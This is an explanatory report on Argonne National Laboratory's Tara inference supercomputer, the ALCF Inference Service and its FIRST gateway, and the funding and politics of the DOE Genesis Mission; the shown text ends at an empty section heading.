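# Tara, Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputer for AI-run science

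## What came online, and the background needed to follow it

Tara is a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory near Chicago. Argonne announced on November 18, 2026 that the machine was in service. It holds 2,688 NVIDIA chips and mainly runs trained AI models that scientists and their AI agents use over the network. In its news release, carried by Targeted News Service, Argonne presented Tara as new capacity for the Genesis Mission, the department's programme to speed up science with AI.

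### The laboratory and its computing facility

The US government set up its national laboratories after the Second World War, partly to house equipment that no university could afford. The Department of Energy described this as one of their original purposes on an archived web page, *large scale scientific instrumentation*. It counted nearly 30,000 researchers a year using the 29 large shared facilities that its Office of Science then had.

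The department calls such a place a user facility, and the DOE Office of Science sets conditions for using the term. The facility must be open to anyone, whatever their nationality or employer, and must allocate time through merit review of the proposed work. Researchers who intend to publish their results pay nothing, while companies that want to keep their results private pay the full cost. The facility also must not compete with something the private sector already offers. That condition fits a little awkwardly with a machine for running AI models, since many companies sell that service. The case for a public one presumably rests on what those companies lack, such as models built for particular sciences and close links to laboratory instruments.

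The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) runs Argonne's supercomputers for outside researchers. It is one of two "leadership computing" facilities in the Department of Energy, according to *What you need to do*, ALCF's guide for new users. The other, the OLCF, is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

### How researchers get time

Any researcher in the world with a large-scale computing problem can apply to the ALCF. INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment), which the two facilities run jointly, allocates most of the computing time. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) puts its share at up to 60%. The webinar lists 30% for the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), which favours projects close to the department's mission, and 10% for the facility directors to award at their discretion. The ALCC share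 can vary, and insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025) puts it at 10% to 30% of each machine.

A team applying to INCITE writes up to 15 pages on the scientific problem, the software and the planned runs, and has to show that it could not do the computation anywhere else. Outside scientists judge the science, while staff at the computing facilities check that the code is ready and uses the hardware efficiently. For the 2027 awards, new proposals were due on June 15, 2026, decisions were due in November, and the awards begin on February 1. A successful team therefore waits more than seven months between applying and its first run.

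Awards come in node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one node, a single server in a supercomputer, for one hour. Just over 140 projects applied for time in 2026, and 75 won it. Applicants asked for 53 million node-hours on Aurora, Argonne's largest machine, about 1.8 times what INCITE had available. The median award on Aurora was 780,000 node-hours, enough to occupy the whole machine for about three days. Michael Borghi of NASA's Glenn Research Center received that amount for research on turbomachinery, plus 654,937 node-hours at Oak Ridge, according to OLCF (2026). Berrill and colleagues reminded applicants that an average award is worth several million dollars.

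Newcomers usually start with smaller allocations. They can request discretionary time year-round, and many use it to collect the performance data that an INCITE proposal needs, as OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026) explains. The ALCF also runs an Early Science Program, which lets teams prepare their software on a new machine before it enters full production, and APEX, which gives AI projects computing time and help from ALCF staff and postdoctoral researchers. A national pilot called NAIRR, run with the National Science Foundation, offers AI computing to US-based researchers and teachers.

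### Aurora and the queue

Aurora opened to researchers in January 2025 with more than 70 projects (Collins, 2025, *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*). It has 10,624 nodes, each with two ordinary processors and six graphics processors (GPUs), for a total of 63,744 GPUs. A GPU carries out thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers designed GPUs to draw images, but the same ability suits physical simulation and AI, and GPUs now do most of the arithmetic in large supercomputers.

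The classic use of such a machine is simulation. To model the air flowing through a turbine, for example, a program divides the space into millions of small cells and computes how pressure and velocity in each cell change over a tiny step of time. Each node computes one block of cells. After every step, the nodes exchange values along the edges of their blocks before starting the next. A run may need thousands of nodes at once for many hours.

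This is why simulation machines work from a queue. A researcher submits a job, specifying how many nodes it needs and for how long, and scheduling software starts it once enough nodes are free. The wait can last hours, or longer for a very big job. That hardly matters for most simulations, because the run itself takes hours and nobody has to watch it. The queue also helps the operators, because expensive hardware seldom stands idle when jobs are always ready to run.

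A researcher who needs an answer right away is an exception under this system. The 2027 INCITE form includes a new question about whether a project needs streaming, real-time or on-demand service, which Berrill and colleagues listed under "special requests". They also warned that a proposal to run millions of small, separate jobs would probably fail, since a less powerful machine could run them.

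Argonne's second simulation machine, Polaris, is much smaller, with 560 nodes and four NVIDIA GPUs in each. INCITE awarded time on it for 2026 but has dropped it for 2027.

### Why a peak speed needs a precision

Supercomputer speed is measured in flops, or floating-point operations per second. A petaflop is a million billion flops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. Aurora's peak is about 2 exaflops, but that figure means little unless the precision of the operations is also given.

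Computers store each value in a fixed number of bits, which limits how many digits they can keep. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, a 16-bit number about three, and an 8-bit number little more than one. Simulations mostly need 64 bits because each time step starts from the result of the one before. They often run for millions of steps, so an early rounding error can grow until it ruins the answer.

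AI models tolerate much rougher arithmetic. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units about as long as a short word, and at each step it scores every token that might come next. It computes the scores from sums over a very large number of parameters, the values it learned in training. Small rounding errors in these sums largely cancel out, and the remaining error seldom changes which token scores highest. So most AI work uses 16 or 8 bits per number, and some now uses 4. Shorter numbers take less memory, and a chip can process more of them per second.

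ALCF's *Supercomputing Resources* lists four machines with GPUs, and the peak speeds in it follow several conventions:

| Machine | Nodes | GPUs per node | Peak speed as listed | Precision as listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 10,624 | 6 | 2 exaflops | none |
| Polaris | 560 | 4 | 34 petaflops; 44 petaflops "of Tensor Core" | none |
| Sophia | 24 | 8 | 3.9 petaflops | 64-bit |
| Minerva | 8 | 8 | 72 petaflops per node; 144 petaflops per node | 8-bit; 4-bit |

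Minerva's peak speed cannot be compared directly with Aurora's, which is for 64-bit arithmetic. Minerva's eight nodes, with 64 GPUs in total, have a peak of 144 petaflops each, or about 1.15 exaflops together. That is more than half of Aurora's figure, but in 64-bit arithmetic Minerva would reach only a few petaflops. Polaris has two peak figures because a manufacturer can include or exclude Tensor Cores, which are circuits inside a GPU that only multiply grids of numbers. The higher figure is also for 64-bit arithmetic, according to OLCF.

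The same problem arises when comparing Argonne's future machines with older ones. Argonne plans a system called Solstice with 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* noted that NVIDIA's speed figures almost certainly refer to 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, so they are not comparable with the figure for El Capitan, a US simulation machine. HotHardware still expects Solstice to be faster at AI.

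### Training, inference and memory

Developers train an AI model by having a computer run through a large body of data repeatedly and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs are good. Inference means running the trained model on new input.

Training, like simulation, ties up many nodes for a long time and can wait in a queue. INCITE already supports training. For example, a University of Michigan team has a million node-hours on Aurora for 2026 to build foundation models for materials. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and then used for many different tasks.

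Inference for human users has almost the opposite requirements. A request may need only a few GPUs for a few seconds, but it arrives without warning, and the person who sent it expects a reply within seconds. Thousands of these requests are also independent of one another, much like the large collections of small jobs that INCITE reviewers turn away.

The main constraint is often memory. While a model runs, its parameters must be in GPU memory, the fast memory attached to the graphics processor. A model with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. The GPUs in Sophia, one of the ALCF's older machines, average about 43 gigabytes each, so the 16-bit version needs at least four of them. One of Minerva's newer GPUs, with about 180 gigabytes, could hold it alone. Each request in progress uses additional memory.

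Loading a large model from disk can take minutes, which is far too slow to do for every request. An inference machine therefore keeps its popular models loaded all day, even when nobody is using them. This wastes some capacity, which the operator of a simulation machine would try hard to avoid. Because these models stay loaded, total GPU memory limits how many can be ready at once. In the subtitle of its Tara release, Argonne emphasized memory rather than speed, citing a hundredfold increase in GPU memory for the ALCF Inference Service, the shared service researchers use to send requests to AI models at the facility.

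Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) compared the service to a cloud offering, in which users reach the models remotely and somebody else looks after the hardware. It has an interactive mode and a batch mode for work that can wait. Eligibility is narrower than for INCITE, which takes applications from anywhere in the world. Woodie (2026), in *New AI Inference Service Now Ready for Science at Argonne*, described the service as open to scientists affiliated with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the Genesis Mission.

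### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal, calls tools and acts on the results. Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature at which a certain alloy melts:

1. The chemist types the goal in plain language.
2. The model writes a plan, for instance to simulate the alloy at five temperatures and see in which runs it turns liquid.
3. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of text with the name of the simulation program and its settings. Ordinary software reads the call and starts the program.
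4. The software adds the result to the text that the model works from: solid at 900 degrees, liquid at 1,000.
5. The model picks the next step, here a finer set of temperatures between those two, and the loop returns to the tool call. It ends when the model judges that it has an answer, or when it reaches a limit that the chemist set.

The model only reads and writes text, and the same kind of program a human chemist would have used simulates the physics. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents of roughly this type, built by Argonne researchers, that carry out a complex materials simulation from start to finish.

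Every pass through the loop takes at least one inference request, and each request has to wait for the previous one to finish. An agent that makes 50 requests and gets each reply in five seconds spends about four minutes waiting for the model. If every request waited in a queue for an hour, the same work would take more than two days. Even with fast inference, a big simulation that the agent starts on Aurora still has to queue like any other job.

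Agents were prominent in the early coverage of Tara. *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, said the system would let AI agents conduct scientific experiments autonomously. "Autonomously" can describe many degrees of independence. In the example above, a person chose the goal, supplied the tools and set the limit, and the agent decided only which steps to take.

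A tool call can also go to a laboratory instrument. The most important one at Argonne is the Advanced Photon Source, where electrons circle a ring about 1.1 kilometres in circumference and give off extremely bright X-rays for dozens of experimental stations, called beamlines. Visiting teams typically get a few days there, and the ALCF already analyses data for some of them quickly enough that they can change an experiment while it is running.

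## The programme behind Tara, October 2025 to November 2026

On October 28, 2025, Argonne announced five new AI systems, all with NVIDIA chips. Most of the announcement was about Solstice, which would be the largest AI supercomputer at any Department of Energy laboratory, and one sentence was about Tara. The table lists the plans described in Argonne's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*.

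| System | GPUs | Partners | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | 100,000 Blackwell | NVIDIA, Oracle | training and running large models for open science |
| Equinox | 10,000 Blackwell | NVIDIA, Oracle | the same, with delivery in 2026 |
| Minerva | no number | NVIDIA, WWT | inference |
| Janus | no number | NVIDIA, HPE | teaching people to use AI and supercomputers |
| Tara | no number | NVIDIA | inference, combined with large simulations |

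Blackwell was NVIDIA's newest generation of GPU at the time. Tara's chips belong to the generation before it, Hopper.

Solstice and Equinox come from a partnership between the department, Argonne, NVIDIA and the cloud company Oracle. The department described this as a new model, with "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". That implies the companies will use part of the machines, but the announcement has no figures on how the partners will split the cost or the GPU time. Oracle also agreed to give the department's researchers immediate access to other Hopper and Blackwell GPUs to use during construction.

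The three smaller systems come from an older partnership with NVIDIA, the supercomputer builder Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), and World Wide Technology (WWT), which assembles and resells computer systems. Argonne said it was working with NVIDIA to "acquire" Tara, which sounds more like an ordinary purchase than a machine shared with its suppliers. Argonne gave no size, delivery date or price.

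### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, four weeks after the Argonne announcement, President Trump signed an executive order that created the Genesis Mission and put the Department of Energy in charge. Energy Secretary Chris Wright chose Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, to lead it.

The mission's goal is to make American scientists and engineers twice as productive within ten years and to double the impact of their work, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy department launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to transform American science and innovation*. The department plans to connect the supercomputers, AI systems and scientific instruments of its 17 national laboratories in a single platform. Roughly 40,000 of its scientists, engineers and technical staff would contribute, along with companies and universities. Gil called the platform a "closed-loop system", meaning roughly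 that the results of experiments and simulations go back to the AI models that proposed them. The department wants to use it for energy, basic science and national security, including the upkeep of nuclear weapons. In its introduction to the department's release, Argonne called Solstice a cornerstone of the mission and counted Tara only as one of "three more" systems.

It will be hard to tell whether productivity has doubled. At a House hearing in December 2025, Gil listed several ways to measure success: AI computing capacity in flops, the size and quality of datasets, the models' problem-solving ability, and whether scientists adopt them (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). None of these tracks the number of discoveries or the cost of each. Tara increased AI computing capacity the day it started up, regardless of how scientists use it.

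Gil also told the committee that AI models can be 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster than traditional systems. Such figures probably describe single steps, such as using a trained model to predict a simulation's outcome instead of computing it in full. A whole project speeds up much less. If simulations take up a tenth of a project's time, making them 1,000 times faster shortens the project by just under 10%. To halve the total time, a team would have to speed up steps that take up more than half of it, including preparing samples, waiting for instruments and interpreting data. This may be one reason the department is so interested in AI agents, which could take over some of the work between calculations.

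### The American Science Cloud and the model consortium

The executive order committed no money, as Zhang noted. The department announced the first large awards in December 2025, totalling more than $320 million for AI in science. According to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), the money came from that year's tax and spending law and other appropriations to the department. The law had set aside $150 million for the department to work towards self-improving AI models for science and engineering, mainly by cleaning up scientific data. It also gave $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons.

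Two of the December awards are directly relevant to Tara. One gave four national laboratories $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to researchers. The cloud is mostly a software layer on machines the laboratories already have or will soon get.

The Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026), a set of slides from March, shows how the layers fit together. The supercomputing centres, other laboratories and commercial cloud companies supply the hardware at the bottom. Above that, shared software handles storage and packages programs to run on different machines. The next layer has the services researchers use: data catalogues, model catalogues, training, simulation and inference. Common interfaces sit on top, along with a single system for checking who users are and how much computing time they have.

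A fusion researcher who wants to compare a new measurement with old simulations would log in once, find the simulations in the data catalogue and pick a suitable model from the model catalogue. The cloud would then send an inference request to a machine that has the model loaded, and the researcher would not need to know which laboratory owns that machine. An agent could follow the same steps, because the plan also includes software for coordinating agents. Tara is at the bottom of this scheme, as hardware for inference. ALCF's *Genesis Mission* lists the ALCF Inference Service, which now runs on Tara, among the facility's contributions to the cloud.

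The other relevant award gave Argonne $30 million to lead the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon. ModCon develops AI models for several fields of science, along with tools for preparing data, coordinating agents and testing the models. The department wants these models to be "self-improving", meaning roughly that they keep learning as new results come in. The cloud gives researchers access to models, some of which ModCon makes. ALCF staff work on both the consortium and the cloud.

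The cloud and the consortium are small compared with the supercomputers. Together they received $70 million. A few months later, the White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for an office that would mainly support three new AI supercomputers.

### HPE describes Tara, March 2026

The next public details about Tara came in March 2026, when its builder, HPE, announced at an NVIDIA conference that it would base the machine on its Cray EX4000, a liquid-cooled supercomputer, and on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper superchips, modules that each join an ordinary processor to a GPU. HPE called the EX4000 "exascale-class", a term that describes the product line rather than Tara's speed. HPE also sells the line in much larger configurations.

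HPE presented Tara as a machine for combining inference with scientific computing. For example, a laboratory could run a language model next to a simulation and let the model examine each result as it comes out. The announcement quoted Rick Stevens, who heads computing research at Argonne, as saying that computing was turning from a tool into "an active collaborator in scientific discovery". Argonne had used the same quotation in October. Janus would be a more conventional system with Hopper GPUs for students and new researchers to practise on.

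The announcement also covered HammerHAI, a system that HPE is building in Stuttgart, Germany. HPE put its price at €55 million (about $65 million), with the cost shared by a European computing agency, the German research ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg. HPE gave neither a price nor a chip count for Tara. HammerHAI's price is a poor guide to what Argonne paid, because HammerHAI uses newer NVIDIA chips and HPE quotes its speed in 4-bit arithmetic.

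### Awards and company credits

By spring 2026 the department had invited teams to compete for $293 million in Genesis research money. Gil said the solicitation was the department's largest ever, about two and a half times the size of the next largest, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). The department received more than 5,000 applications and on July 22 announced 278 winners, roughly one in 18. Even if the winners shared the entire $293 million, the average award would be only about $1 million.

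Larger awards followed on October 8. The department gave $159 million to 12 "Phase II" projects, an average of about $13 million, which brought the total for the first year to 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several of them:

- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, will build a detailed computer model of its experimental fusion device SPARC and use it to plan how to operate the real one.
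- The University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold, to provide training data for AI models that could help engineer crops and microbes.
- A team led by the University of California Irvine will develop several cooperating AI agents to map and manage underground reservoirs for geothermal energy.
- Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory will lead work on a shared AI platform to design particle accelerators and run them autonomously.

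The department now calls the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence." Judging by the descriptions, most of them are tools for a single field. On the same day, the department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

The awards pay for research teams, which need somewhere to run their models. The ALCF Inference Service is open to scientists affiliated with the Genesis Mission, so many of the 297 projects could presumably use Tara.

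They will also have commercial alternatives. The White House announced on October 8 that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which brings together companies, universities and laboratories. NVIDIA pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic and Google also contributed.

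A computing credit lets a researcher use a company's service up to a certain value, at prices the company normally sets. Credits therefore cannot pay a postdoctoral researcher's salary, and they probably cost the donor less than their face value. Microsoft said in July that $40 million of the $60 million it offered was credits to spend over three years, and the rest was engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*).

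Companies both give to the programme and benefit from it. The department required large teams applying for the $293 million to include a private partner, and Wilkinson found that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the participants in the July awards. NVIDIA, the biggest donor, also supplies the chips in all five Argonne systems.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, announced in July that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, the largest figure attached to the effort. About 15 agencies now take part. The commitment was not simply extra money for science. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* described it as a sign that the administration was moving research spending towards AI projects. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports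 that Kratsios said on the day of the announcement that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027.

### Is Genesis taking money from other research?

Scientists began to worry about this as soon as Genesis started. In November 2025 the department reorganised, creating separate offices for fusion and for AI and quantum computing. The journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that these offices would take over parts of the Office of Science, which has a budget of $8.2 billion and is the largest US funder of the physical sciences. One observer of the department told him, "We can't abandon the rest of science."

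The worry grew in March 2026, when the department said it would merge its programmes for high energy physics and nuclear physics. All the physicists who spoke to ScienceInsider expected their programmes to lose money to Genesis, though they did not point to a particular transfer of funds. Nadia Fomin, a nuclear physicist at the University of Tennessee, said that her colleagues were "very worried".

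*DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the administration's budget request for 2027 would cut the Office of Science by 13%, or $1.1 billion, to $7.14 billion. Biological and environmental research would lose 54%, basic energy sciences 20%, and high energy physics and nuclear physics 9% each, while advanced computing research would lose only 1%. The request also included $1.2 billion for the new Office of AI and Quantum to support Equinox, Solstice and Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge. The money would cover running costs, building upgrades and some quantum research.

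The $1.2 billion would have come from money that Congress had already given the department for hydrogen projects, outside the Office of Science. Although the two amounts are very close, the request is therefore better evidence of the administration's priorities than of a transfer from physics to AI.

The evidence that Genesis overlaps with earlier programmes is stronger. As Zhang noted, the $320 million from December 2025 appears to combine new initiatives with AI projects that the department had already planned. Some of the competitions opened in 2024, before Genesis existed. Putting the Genesis name on an existing AI project makes the programme look bigger than it is but takes no money from other research, whereas researchers in a field such as physics lose out if the department uses that field's money to start new AI work. The published totals do not separate these cases, so they do not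 show how much money, if any, has moved.

Some critics see value in Genesis but are concerned about the rest of federal research. At the December hearing Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House energy subcommittee, welcomed the mission but said that the administration had cancelled billions of dollars in grants and fired "world-class scientists". Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 million bet to supercharge science faces spending headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a larger federal research portfolio and not replace the work of other agencies. This objection matters even to people who care only about AI, because someone has to pay for the experiments that produce data for training models.

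Gil disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds in an interview for Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. He has argued to Congress that Genesis needs more money. In June he said that lawmakers should spend more on research and development in general and pass a law to make the mission permanent. In November he said that a shortage of money was keeping Genesis from having the impact it should, as Wilkinson reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, also argues for more money, but only once the department has set clearer goals. It contrasts the mission's 26 challenges with the Manhattan Project's single goal.

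Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request for the AI and quantum office, Wilkinson reported, and a Senate draft from November would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Lawmakers have not agreed on a final budget for 2027. A temporary law keeps the department at 2026 spending levels until December 11, so the proposed cuts to the Office of Science have not taken effect. If Congress gives Genesis much less than Gil wants, he will have to scale back his plans or, as the physicists fear, find more of the money inside existing budgets.

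Tara's own funding is less clear. It was not among the three supercomputers in the $1.2 billion request, and Argonne had started acquiring it before Genesis existed. The most likely source is the department's ordinary budget for computing facilities, but neither Argonne nor HPE said so in its first announcement.

### Where the machines stand

Argonne put Tara into service on November 18, 2026, just under 13 months after first announcing it. Two days later Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, reported that Lux was running at Oak Ridge. Lux uses chips from AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in GPUs, so the department is not relying on one supplier for all its new AI machines. Amir called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer, although Argonne had already presented Tara as new capacity for the mission. They probably differ over what counts as a Genesis supercomputer, since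 the department planned Lux as one of its main Genesis machines, whereas Tara came out of an older partnership and joined the programme later.

ALCF already lists Minerva among its machines, but Tara has 42 times as many GPUs. Janus was still a plan in March 2026, when HPE said it would install the system at Argonne.

The two larger machines, Equinox and Solstice, are further behind. Argonne originally expected Equinox in 2026 and gave no date for Solstice. In July 2026, ALCF still described both as in the early stages of development. If built as planned, Equinox will have nearly four times as many GPUs as Tara, and Solstice about 37 times as many.

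## May 2026: the inference service Tara was built to extend

Argonne launched the ALCF Inference Service on May 26, 2026, about six months before Tara joined it. It was the first service of its kind for open science, according to *Argonne Launches First Large-Scale AI Inference Service for Open Science*. Researchers had been using an early version since July 2024, according to *FIRST*, a 2025 paper by its developers, Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues. The service runs on the Federated Inference Resource Scheduling Toolkit (FIRST). "Federated" means that researchers can reach several separate machines through one entry point.

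In roughly its first ten months, the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users and generated over 10 billion tokens. More than half of the requests arrived in just 49 batches, large files of requests that a machine processes in one job. By December 2025 the number of users had nearly tripled to about 220, but the totals had grown only to about 10 million requests and 11 billion tokens, according to *Deploying AI Inference Services at ALCF* (Tanikanti, Uram and colleagues, 2025). A few people generating text in bulk therefore probably accounted for most of the early use. The largest use in December was still generating synthetic data, artificial examples for training other models.

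### Sophia and Metis

The service started on Sophia, whose 192 NVIDIA A100 GPUs have 8.32 terabytes of memory in total. Only ten of its 24 nodes are reserved for inference, according to ALCF's user guide. Five always hold popular models, and the other five switch between models as researchers request them. The ten nodes have 3.2 terabytes of GPU memory, based on the hardware list in *ALCF Inference Service* (Salim, 2026), a set of training slides from August.

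Metis uses chips that SambaNova designs specifically for AI. In December 2025, Metis had two nodes with 16 chips each, and by August 2026 it had six nodes. The original 32 chips had 48 terabytes of memory, far more than Sophia has, but most of that is ordinary computer memory, which is slower than the memory attached to a GPU.

Nextgov reported at the launch that the service would also use Aurora. ALCF names only Sophia and Metis as the machines running the service at that time and describes Aurora as a separate resource that works alongside them.

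### One request, step by step

Suppose a chemist has written a program that asks a language model to find the reaction temperature in a paragraph from a journal article.

1. **Login.** The chemist first logs in through Globus Auth, an identity service for research institutions. It forwards the chemist to the login page of their own institution and then issues a temporary digital key. The key lasts 48 hours and the program can renew it automatically, but the chemist has to log in again every 30 days.
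2. **Sending.** The program sends the key, the name of a model, the paragraph and the question over the internet. The request has the same format as a request to OpenAI's commercial service, so software written for OpenAI's models needs only a few changed settings.
3. **Checking.** The request arrives at the gateway, a program that runs separately from the supercomputers. The gateway checks the key and the user's permissions, rejects badly formed requests, limits how fast requests can come in and keeps a log.
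4. **Choosing a machine.** Usually the chemist has already chosen Sophia or Metis, because the web address for the request includes the machine's name. The developers have also tested automatic selection. Their gateway looked first for a machine where the model was already running or queued, then for one with free nodes, and otherwise took the first machine on its list.
5. **Passing it on.** For Sophia, the gateway hands the request to Globus Compute, a service that starts programs on remote computers. Globus Compute checks the permissions again and forwards the request to software on Sophia, which will run only functions that the administrators have approved in advance.
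6. **Running the model.** On Sophia's nodes, a serving engine called vLLM keeps the model in GPU memory. It handles many requests together, producing one token for each in a single pass through the model. When one request finishes, another can take its place.
7. **Returning the answer.** The text goes back through Globus Compute and the gateway to the chemist's program.

Automatic selection was only a trial on Sophia and Polaris, and in December 2025 the developers still listed better routing between machines as future work.

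Globus Compute runs in Amazon's cloud, so the chemist's paragraph and the answer both pass through a commercial data centre. The developers describe FIRST as a way to generate text "without relying on commercial cloud infrastructure", which is true of the model but not of the route that requests and answers take.

Requests to Metis avoid this detour because the gateway connects to it directly. This makes replies noticeably faster, as the developers told users in December. However, Metis offered only two models in June 2026, the same two as six months earlier, and did not support tool calling. An AI agent that relied on the service's standard tool-calling feature therefore had to use Sophia and its slower route.

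### When the model is not in memory

Woodie reported that the service offers about 35 models but keeps only about ten in memory at a time. The rest need a "cold start", in which FIRST submits a job to Sophia's scheduler, just as a researcher running a simulation would, and the job waits until enough GPUs are free. The node then copies the model's parameters from storage into GPU memory. The first request to an inactive model can take 10 to 15 minutes, or longer if the service is busy.

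A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of GPU memory and fits on one of Sophia's GPUs. One with 405 billion parameters can need 800 gigabytes or more, which requires at least three of the reserved nodes to coordinate the loading. The chat website shows whether each model is live, starting, queued or offline, and programs can look up the same information.

After a cold start, the model can stay in memory for up to 24 hours. If nobody uses it for two hours, the service removes it and frees the GPUs.

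This arrangement lets inference run alongside other jobs on a machine with a conventional job scheduler. Each copy of a model occupies nodes for a limited time, like any other long job. When requests exceed what one copy can handle, FIRST submits another job to start a second copy. Several models can also share a node. On a node with eight GPUs, for instance, a 70-billion-parameter model might use six while two small models use the others. The reserved nodes are the main exception made for interactive users.

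Batch mode is closer to ordinary supercomputing. A researcher puts up to 150,000 requests in a file on ALCF's storage system, and the service runs the whole file as a separate job, with its own copy of the model that other users don't share. The researcher doesn't have to keep a connection open. In one example from the user guide, a batch of 100,000 requests took 7.7 hours and returned 99,985 responses.

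The developers recommend batches mainly for more than 10,000 requests, where the time needed to load the model hardly matters. In their test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 409 seconds, including loading time. A copy of the model already in memory could answer the same number of interactive requests in under two minutes.

### Speed and waiting time

The developers tested the service on Sophia with 1,000 prompts from real conversations between people and chatbots. They sent the prompts as fast as possible to see how the system behaved when overloaded. Most of their tests used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

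| Model and route | Requests per second | Tokens per second | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, one copy, without FIRST | 5.8 | 1,054 | 80.2 seconds |
| Llama 70B, one copy, through FIRST | 9.2 | 1,677 | 46.9 seconds |
| Llama 70B, four copies, through FIRST | 23.9 | 4,131 | 16.0 seconds |
| Llama 8B, through FIRST | 25.1 | 3,283 | 16.3 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI | 6.7 | 1,199 | 2.0 seconds |

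The gateway makes an overloaded system faster because it holds incoming requests and passes them to vLLM in a steadier stream. Without it, all the requests go straight to vLLM, whose own web server had trouble accepting so many at once. Newer versions of vLLM may have less trouble with this, so the advantage could have shrunk since the test.

FIRST is slower under light use. At one request per second, the median wait was 9.2 seconds with FIRST and 3.0 seconds without it. An agent that made 50 such requests one after another would wait nearly eight minutes with FIRST and two and a half minutes without it. On the overloaded single copy, the same agent would wait about 39 minutes. For agents, waiting time therefore matters more than total tokens per second.

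At first, the gateway could process only nine requests at a time, and it checked for finished answers every two seconds. The developers rewrote it to accept new requests while waiting for old ones to finish. They also stopped it from repeating identity checks with Globus, which saved another two seconds per request.

In the same test, four copies produced only 2.9 times as many tokens per second as one. The developers attributed the shortfall to Globus Compute, which could not distribute requests among the copies fast enough. This could become a serious problem on a machine with hundreds of nodes, which is presumably one reason the gateway connects directly to newer hardware such as Metis and Minerva.

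The comparison with OpenAI is less informative than it looks, because OpenAI limits how many requests a customer can send. Its 6.7 requests per second may reflect that limit rather than the capacity of its computers. The size of GPT-4o mini is also an estimate. The difference in waiting time is more meaningful, since someone asking a single question would notice it.

Chat users share the same capacity. In a two-minute test with 700 simultaneous requests through the chat website, Llama 70B produced 1,372 tokens per second, or about two tokens per second for each request. That is slower than most people read, and too slow for comfortable conversation. The website itself may be able to support many users without becoming a bottleneck, as the developers concluded, but the model behind it was too slow at that load.

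### The evaluation of 15 models

One early project used the service to compare 15 language models, including versions of AuroraGPT, Argonne's family of models for science, and open models from other developers. Researchers tested them against custom models trained on private collections of scientific text. They wanted to know how accurately each model handled specialist vocabulary, and whether larger models were worth the extra computing.

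The project made more than 50,000 requests and generated over a million tokens, and it took about 40% less time than deploying the models by hand. To compare models by hand, someone has to reserve nodes, set up the serving software, load the model and check that it works, then repeat this for the next model. With FIRST, the researchers could change the model's name in their program and resend the same questions.

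The result is probably better evidence that the service saves labour than that it scales well. ALCF's annual report cites it as evidence of scaling. Generating the answers was probably a small part of the work, because they averaged only about 20 tokens if the total was close to a million, and even the 70-billion-parameter model in the speed test could have answered 50,000 requests in about an hour and a half. The developers did not publish hours for either approach, and a project that uses only one model would save much less.

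The figures in another case study are hard to reconcile. The developers describe a batch of 10,000 requests that generated over a million tokens of synthetic data at 25,000 tokens per second. The batch took just under 24 hours instead of an estimated two days, but at that speed a million tokens would take 40 seconds. Perhaps the job produced far more text than the paper implies, or most of the time went to something other than generating text.

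### What the service offers and who can use it

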